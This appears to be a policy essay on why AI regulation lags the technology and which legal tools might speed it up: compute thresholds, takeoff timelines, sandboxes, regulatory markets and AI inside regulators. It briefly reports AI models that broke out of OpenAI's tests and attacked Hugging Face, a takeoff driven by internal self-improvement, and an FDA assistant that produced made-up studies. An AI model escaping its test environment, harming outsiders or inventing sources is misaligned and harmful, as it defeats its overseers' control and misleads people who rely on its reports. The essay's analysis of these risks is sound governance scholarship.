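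Better algorithms have a similar effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons (plausibly 31 to 71 per cent) comes from algorithmic progress and the rest from more computing power. If the horizon doubles every 131 days and the two shares simply add up, the horizon of models trained with a fixed amount of computation would still double about every nine months. A model just below the EU's threshold today could then manage tasks roughly 14 times as long as a model just below it could in December 2023, when negotiators agreed the figure.

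Caputo also thinks the Act's vocabulary is becoming outdated. It regulates "models", while the risk may come increasingly from the systems and agents that companies build around them. The Act lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but he expects officials to rely on the threshold because it gives them a clear cutoff. Relying on it works while a few known companies lead the field, but it works less well if many smaller ones can reach the frontier by other means.

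Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes the turn to reasoning models as the second shift to overtake the Act's drafters, after the rise of general-purpose models. It concludes that nobody yet knows enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively, but supports transparency rules in the meantime.

The damage so far looks smaller than Caputo feared. The largest developers still train above 10^25 operations, so the threshold still covers the companies it was meant for, and the AI Office has sent its extra questions to developers in the upper tier. Training a reasoning model also takes computation, which arguably counts towards the total. But the threshold gets worse each year at separating dangerous models from harmless ones. Delay is only part of the reason, because a threshold adopted on the day somebody thought of it would also have become less accurate over time.

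### A takeoff that lasts five years

These lags support an argument about AI "takeoff", the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People usually call a takeoff fast if it takes days or months, but for political control, its length should be compared with the time governments need to respond. If it takes five years to bring a law into force, a five-year takeoff could be over before any binding rule applied to it, leaving voters and legislators with no more say than if it had happened overnight.

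The argument assumes that governments take several years to respond to new technology, and that AI developers can carry on without permission in the meantime. It also assumes that neither the AI nor its developers make a mistake so obvious that politicians act sooner.

Agencies with existing powers have often adopted narrow rules in less than the five years assumed in the argument, as China did nine months after ChatGPT's release. Five years is a much better estimate for enforcement. The European Commission could not compel an AI developer to do anything until 44 months after the release, and if its first case takes as long as its cases against online platforms, the first fine will come five and a half to six and a half years after the release.

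Biotechnology is the best counterexample, because the NIH had interim rules seven months after the public call for a pause. But the NIH's influence came from its grants, whereas frontier AI developers are funded by private investors and customers. To repeat the NIH's success, a regulator would need to control something that AI companies depend on as much as biologists depended on grants. Access to advanced chips is probably the nearest equivalent.

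Governments can use laws already in force, which weakens the second assumption. The US Commerce Department's export directive against Anthropic and California's suit against OpenAI show that an alarmed government can do so within months.

Most of these powers, however, concern what a company sells or the harm it does to others. A takeoff could happen largely inside a company, with AI models improving their successors long before a release, and officials can hardly respond to an acceleration they don't know about. The AI Act exempts most research before a model goes on the market, and the public may learn little about such work even when an outside group has examined it, as Anthropic's redactions show.

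The third assumption now looks weak because AI agents have already made conspicuous mistakes. But the response to the Hugging Face attack suggests that such mistakes speed up the use of existing powers more reliably than they produce new ones. More careful systems would also give less warning, which would strengthen the original argument.

How much this matters depends on how long a takeoff would last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that AI has already doubled the pace of progress there. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Compounding can fit endless doublings into a limited time. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, they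 would take 3.6/0.1 = 36 months in total, a month less than the EU took to adopt the AI Act.

No real process can double forever, and the acceleration could stop early. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but calls a runaway acceleration "far from inevitable". A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress even if AI supplied unlimited labour. A twofold speed-up without such a shortage rules out only the strongest versions of the argument that computing power limits progress.

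If a takeoff took a year, governments would have to rely almost entirely on powers they already hold. Of the five frontier AI measures with known drafting times, only China's went from first draft to legal effect in well under a year. If a takeoff took five years, a statute that a legislature began in 2027 could apply in time, provided it covered what companies do with their models before release.

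## Methods proposed for keeping law up to date

Most proposals for keeping law current are meant to avoid passing a new statute each time a technology changes. One option is a broad, technology-neutral law that courts apply to new cases, but courts usually act only after harm has occurred. Marchant (2011) discussed remedies in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the volume on the pacing problem, and governments have since tried several of them on AI.

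### Delegated acts and codes of practice

A delegated act lets the European Commission change details of an EU law by itself. Under the AI Act, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Laws agreed at first reading take 17 months on average, so delegated acts remove most of the negotiation, but they do not shorten the time officials take to decide what to change.

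The AI Act's compute threshold is a good test because the Commission must keep it up to date. The European Commission's copy of Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons to change the threshold, but it was still 10^25 operations in September 2026.

France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold for "systemic" AI models to spare local firms, and the Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 on an update (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposed regular reviews. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). But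 in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

Keeping a threshold up to date is difficult partly because it could mean either raising or lowering it. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a quarter each year. After two years, a threshold meant to cover only the frontier should rise from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26, while one meant to cover every model as capable as the original ones should fall to about 6 × 10^23. These thresholds differ by a factor of 256, and a faster process for updating the law cannot settle which one lawmakers wanted.

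Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, criticised the Act for setting the threshold "without provisions to update or revisit it". They overlooked the power to update it in Article 51, but they also suggested criteria that would trigger a review, which the Act lacks. Officials who disagree about the right number can therefore leave it unchanged. The 2026 amendment, reproduced in AI Act Documents, does set a deadline for some other delegated acts. The Commission must adopt measures by 2 August 2027 on high-risk products that already face equivalent duties under other EU safety laws.

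The European Commission says it can also classify models one by one, based on their autonomy or use of tools. This fits the technology better than a single number does, but staff have to study each model.

Experts can also revise a code of practice without amending the law behind it. The AI Act's code was late, but its signatories have already discussed additions. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal that each developer estimate when its future models will exceed the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The Commission might combine these estimates into an industry-wide forecast. If the forecasts were accurate, officials could start work before a risk appeared, which a faster procedure alone would not achieve. Because developers would be forecasting their own regulatory burden, somebody would have to compare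 the forecasts with what happened.

Critics of both methods worry that officials will make political choices that voters cannot trace. The EU treaties limit delegated acts to the "non-essential" parts of a law, and Parliament or the Council can block one. These safeguards address the worry well when a delegated act changes a technical threshold. The "non-essential" limit is also why the Commission cannot use a delegated act to change the AI Act's research exemption.

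### Review dates and sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, while a review clause only requires somebody to examine the law again. Both are meant to reduce how long outdated rules stay in force, but neither makes the first rule on a new technology arrive sooner.

Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed laws with sunset clauses, under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended these laws. Reviewing every agency took legislators a great deal of time, and most agencies survived.

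An expiry date worked better for the trading halts that followed the 2010 flash crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission had approved them as a trial, so it had to keep revisiting them. It extended the trial several times, and from April 2013 the exchanges replaced the halts with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent price. The bands were also a trial until 2019. The agency had two advantages that a legislature renewing a law on frontier AI would lack: it could renew or replace the rule on its own authority, and each day of trading gave it more data.

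A sunset clause may cause a useful law to lapse because legislators are deadlocked. In the US Congress, where the two parties disagree about state AI laws, opponents of a federal safety law could end it just by blocking a vote to renew it. A review clause avoids this risk but is easier to ignore. The AI Act requires the Commission to review its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double 13 times between one full report and the next.

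Reopening a law may not improve it, either. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, concluded in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's 2026 amendment was more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, often with temporary relief from some rules. The company spends less time waiting for permission, and the regulator sees the product before writing general rules about it.

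Britain's financial regulator opened an influential sandbox in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital in the two years after entering it. This suggests the sandbox reduced investors' uncertainty, but it is little evidence of whether customers were safer or the regulator wrote better rules.

Utah is a smaller but more relevant example. In 2024 the state created an office that can agree to relax rules for companies testing AI. The office chose mental health chatbots as its first subject. In March 2025 the state passed a law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what companies do with users' data. Legislators had something specific to act on within a year, although they might have passed a similar law without the office.

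The EU's sandboxes are themselves late. The AI Act required every member state to have at least one in operation by 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment moved the deadline to the second half of 2027. Uuk reports that in November national governments were still exchanging experiences of setting up and running them.

A regulator that works closely with a few firms may come to share their view of the rules, and firms outside the sandbox may suspect favouritism. Publishing the results and limiting the length of each test would help with both problems. Participants also remain liable under the AI Act for damage to others during a test. But sandboxes rely on the assumption that a failed test does limited harm, which is reasonable for a lending app but much less so for a model like those that broke out of OpenAI's tests and attacked Hugging Face.

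### Planned revision of air and medicine rules

Adaptive regulation includes both a review date and a plan for obtaining the evidence the review will need. The usual example is the US air quality standards, which the EPA reviews every five years with advice from an independent scientific panel.

The five-year reviews have led the EPA to tighten its limits, but slowly. It set an annual limit for fine particles of 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 and lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. It left its 1978 limit for lead unchanged for 30 years, although the schedule required about six reviews in that time, and then cut it by 90%. The deadline worked mainly because outsiders could sue to enforce it.

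The 1997 particle standard also shows how planned revision can settle a dispute about evidence. Industry groups attacked the two studies that linked fine particles to early death. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund jointly, obtained the original data and confirmed the main findings in 2000. The EPA had already adopted the standard, so checking the evidence did not delay it.

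Planned revision lets medicines go on sale sooner. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious illness on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, if the maker then tests whether patients benefit. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the agency approved this way between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, 29 had full approval, makers had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still undecided. Only 20 of the 46 had a follow-up trial showing that patients lived longer or better.

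So the FDA gave full approval to at least nine uses without evidence of that kind. Withdrawal can also be slow. The agency approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 a large follow-up trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Collingridge would have expected this, since patients and companies come to depend on a provisional product. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the follow-up trial be under way before approval, which at least makes it harder for a company to delay it.

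Reuel and Undheim want AI rules to work in a similar way, with binding minimum standards that officials keep revising as they learn. They acknowledge that constant revision could leave companies uncertain and give industry more chances to influence the rules. AI also differs from medicine because a drug company can stop selling a failed drug, whereas nobody can reliably get back every copy of a model once its developer has let people download it.

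### Soft law and standards

Soft law can appear quickly because it doesn't have to pass through a legislature. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant counted 634 soft-law programmes for AI published between 2001 and 2019, most of them in the last few years of that period. Only about three in ten publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The share that anyone enforced was probably lower, because an organisation can mention a mechanism, such as a complaints committee, and never use it.

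The usual complaint about soft law is that a company can ignore a code when doing so is profitable. Some codes have had more force, such as the rules that followed Asilomar, and others have served as drafts for legislation, as the industry's safety pledges did for California's SB 53. In both cases, the effect depended on support from somebody with money or legal power.

Technical standards can be as slow as laws, as the EU found with its high-risk rules. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Chris Meserole, who runs an association of frontier AI developers, complained that the international standard on AI risk management took four to five years.

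China was quicker, and by 2024 a standards committee had turned its 2023 generative AI measures into numerical tests (Hadfield and Clark, 2026, *Regulatory Markets*). A developer must keep one bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first kind and no more than 5 per cent of the second. These requirements are clear, but they mostly test whether a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects. It is much harder to write a reliable test for whether a model would help with a cyberattack.

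Hadfield and Clark also think that standards bodies should not make some of these choices. Engineers can reasonably decide how to stop a boiler exploding, since everyone agrees on the goal. An international report on AI bias, by contrast, offers statistical measures for what courts treat as a question of discrimination law. They think a more open committee would not solve this, because its members would still not answer to voters.

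### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark's alternative is a "regulatory market". A government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. AI companies must hire one of them, but can choose which. The private regulators write the detailed requirements and develop the tests, and the government audits their results. The government would no longer have to write technical rules, which Hadfield and Clark think is the part of the process it does worst.

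Their example is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The government first announces the date from which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts then examines each company that applies for a license. The standard might be high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks on the model would not make terrorists more able to produce certain toxins. The panel decides what "high confidence" requires and can require more as attackers improve, without a change in the law. Testing companies have a commercial reason to invent better tests.

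Regulatory markets could also reduce the need for international agreement. Governments spent 20 years from 1992 trying to harmonise their rules on medical devices, and failed. In a regulatory market, each country could license the private regulators it trusted, and a developer could choose one that several countries had licensed.

Regulators paid by the companies they oversee may compete to be lenient. Credit rating agencies gave high grades to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Boeing did much of the certification work on its own 737 MAX, two of which crashed. Hadfield and Clark raise both cases and blame weak public oversight. The rating agencies were legally protected from liability for their errors and had no formal supervision, and the American aviation regulator had too little money to check Boeing's work properly. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, a lenient regulator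 could lose its licence, and its competitors would have a reason to report it.

That reply assumes the government is willing and able to cancel a licence. Hadfield and Clark concede that their model cannot supply political will, and that officials would still need technical expertise. They expect oversight to get easier in an industry where the government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so oversight there would get little or no easier. Several regulators would also struggle to stay in business with so few customers, which Hadfield and Clark recognise as a threat to competition.

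Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in December 2019, when GPT-2 was the best-known language model, but nobody has tested the full scheme on frontier AI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version of the idea. A public commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit AI developers every year. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models, but would lose this protection if they behaved recklessly or deceitfully. Ball compares AI developers with telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue merely because the fraudster used a phone.

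Ball would leave a certified developer fully liable if its own model escaped from a test and harmed outsiders, so certification would not have shielded OpenAI from claims over the Hugging Face attack. But certification would stop some victims of misuse from suing the company most able to pay. Ball answers that only about half the money from American injury lawsuits reaches victims, and he suggests that legislators could limit the protection to damage below, say, $500 million.

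He proposes a collective penalty to discourage leniency. If the commission cancels a private body's licence for negligence, every developer certified by that body loses its protection. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid a body that also certifies careless ones.

Whether this works depends on how likely the commission is to act. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $10 million, legal protection is worth $200 million to the developer, and there is a 10 per cent chance that one of the body's clients causes serious harm. If the commission always cancels the body's licence after such harm, the developer's expected loss is 0.1 × $200 million = $20 million, which is more than it saves. If the commission cancels only three times in ten, the expected loss falls to $6 million, and the lenient body is cheaper. The developer breaks even if the commission cancels half the time. But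 officials may hesitate to use a penalty that also hits innocent companies.

Private checking had support from inside the industry by 2026. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and for an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the EU had already written much of this into law. Ball thinks private bodies could also help with coordination by passing safety information between competitors that might break competition law if they shared it directly. But an evaluator must be able to publish its findings, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show that this is not guaranteed.

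### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball also questions whether a "model" is the right thing to regulate. Developers now adjust their models almost weekly, and future models may keep learning after release, so it could become hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. A fixed compute threshold also covers more firms, including smaller ones, as computing gets cheaper. He would instead place duties on the few companies at the frontier, covering their research, their security practices and all their models, including those they use only internally.

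Bank supervision works this way, with examiners looking at how a bank manages risk rather than approving each loan. For AI, the method would make a law less likely to need revision, though it would not bring a first law any sooner. It could also cover dangerous work before release, which the AI Act's research exemption and several American texts leave out.

The law would still need a test for which companies it covers, and that test can go out of date too. A revenue threshold, like the $500 million in the AI Kill Switch Act, would miss a start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has nothing to sell yet. Spending on AI research is probably a better measure, because a company has to spend that money before it can build a model. If frontier models become cheap to train, that threshold will fail as well. A legislature could guard against this by keeping a separate rule for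 any model with certain dangerous abilities, whoever made it.

### AI in the regulator's office

Both proposals for private regulation assume that AI will help regulate. Hadfield and Clark imagine software that continuously samples a bank's transactions, and Ball expects AI to write tests and monitor compliance. Governments have begun to try simpler versions of this.

In May 2025 the British government reported the first use of a tool called Consult, which sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials checked the results and found that the tool had identified nearly the same themes as they had. This use is promising because it speeds up a necessary step and people can check a sample of the work.

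American officials have been more ambitious. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that a government efficiency team had built a tool to help eliminate half of about 200,000 federal regulations. At the housing department, the tool had reviewed more than 1,000 regulatory sections in under two weeks, although an employee said it had misread some of them. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Officials hoped to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

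OSHA's standards took an average of 54 months to reach the draft stage, but the causes GAO identified were mostly evidence-gathering, consultation and changing priorities, which faster drafting with AI would not remove. Judges could also strike down a rule if its AI-written draft cited evidence incorrectly, just as they struck down OSHA's fastest standard.

A company that opposes a draft rule could also use AI to generate thousands of pages of detailed objections at almost no cost. The agency could use AI to answer them, but a court would still have to decide whether the answers were adequate. It isn't clear whether agencies or companies would gain more from AI.

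The evidence on checking compliance is also mixed. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects and choosing factories to inspect. CNN reported the next month that some employees had found made-up studies in its output. Such an error in a drug review could mislead the people deciding whether patients get the drug, which is more serious than a false lead about a factory that wastes a day of an inspector's time.

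### Which delays the methods address

Law can lag for a long time because nobody in government has recognised the problem, or because the formal steps are slow. The table groups the methods according to which of these two causes they address.

| Method | Slow recognition | Slow procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated acts | No | Yes, once officials agree on a change |
| Codes of practice | Only if they require forecasts or reports | Yes |
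| Sunset and review clauses | For old rules only | No |
| Sandboxes | Yes, for the products tested | Slightly |
| Planned revision | Yes, if someone has to produce evidence | Slightly |
| Soft law | No | Yes, but often without enforcement |
| Technical standards | No | Only if the committee is quick |
| Licensed private bodies | Yes, if they report what they find | Yes, for technical detail |
| Company-based rules | Yes, if they cover work before release | No, but the rules may need fewer revisions |
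| AI used by regulators | Possibly | Yes, for drafting and sorting comments |

Most methods that speed up procedure need an existing statute or agency to build on. They would have done little to shorten the long period before governments published their first plans for social media, because there was no procedure to speed up. Methods that help with recognition make somebody produce information early, and companies usually have that information first.

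Some causes of delay are in neither column. A quicker rule would not have enlarged the 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described. A better procedure also cannot make people agree about who should bear the cost of a rule, which Ogburn saw as an obstacle a century ago. Officials may also leave a quick procedure unused, as the Commission did with the compute threshold.

A sunset clause addresses indecision, because the law expires if legislators do nothing, but it can only remove a rule. Where a rule is missing, the equivalent would be a requirement that takes effect unless the government decides otherwise, such as a ban on releasing the most capable models without a licence. The ban would end the lag for those models on the day it took effect, but developers would then face regulatory delay.
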